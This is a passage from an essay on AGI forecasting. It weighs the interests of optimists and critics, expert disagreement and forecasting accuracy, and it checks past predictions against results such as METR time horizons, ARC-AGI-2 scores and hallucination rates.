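Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Fortune (2025) reports that many academics regard AI companies' claims about AGI as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Altman and Amodei both need that investment to continue.

The critics have interests as well. Sutskever and LeCun have each founded a company that depends on investors believing a different approach is needed. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, works at IBM, and she argues in *Beyond big models*, on IBM's site, that bigger models may not be enough. Academics can't afford the largest training runs, so they have a professional reason to think ideas matter more. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who sat on the AAAI panel, told reporters that investing so heavily in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the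 results had always seemed "misplaced". The critics' interests don't make these arguments wrong.

I would give more weight to people who speak against their interest. Hassabis could raise money and sell products more easily if he said that no breakthrough is needed.

Agreement about particular faults also deserves more weight than agreement about dates. Hassabis, Alexander and AAAI's panel all name continual learning and memory as weaknesses. People who work with these systems every day are well placed to notice what the systems can't do, but much less able to say whether a hundred times more computing would fix it, because nobody has tried. Experts can disagree widely even on a narrow question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the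 most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

Expertise does not guarantee better forecasts either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

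### Predictions that can be checked

Sceptics have tended to be wrong about capability, and optimists about dependability.

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. In 2025, Brookings published the claim that language models "show no signs" of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. METR's figures show the opposite, with the 50% time horizon growing at least 16-fold in little more than a year. Time horizons aren't the only possible measure, but this growth makes it hard to say that the field had stopped advancing.

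ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2025, the best systems scored in the low single digits, and the foundation argued that scaling up existing methods wouldn't be enough. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved just over half of the puzzles. This result proves the foundation wrong only if the reasoning training behind it counts as an existing method. AAAI's question is ambiguous in the same way.

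The sceptics have done better on dependability. Marcus's essay was largely about errors that nobody could rule out, and models still make them. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucination would be largely eliminated by 2025. Brookings reports that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, made up answers about 37% of the time on one test. That was an improvement on nearly 60% for GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model, but OpenAI's reasoning models from that period did worse than GPT-4.5.

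Optimists have also predicted general AI too early. Amodei said it "could come as early as 2026", and by November few people thought it had, though some of the Cybernews respondents did. His wording also allowed for a later date. Self-driving is an older example. *AI Perception vs. Reality* points out that forecasts that turned out to be wildly optimistic had already led social scientists to study what displaced truck drivers might do next.

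These are a few conspicuous cases, and failed predictions are easy to find on both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a fairer test because it recorded everyone's answers in advance. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

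The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.
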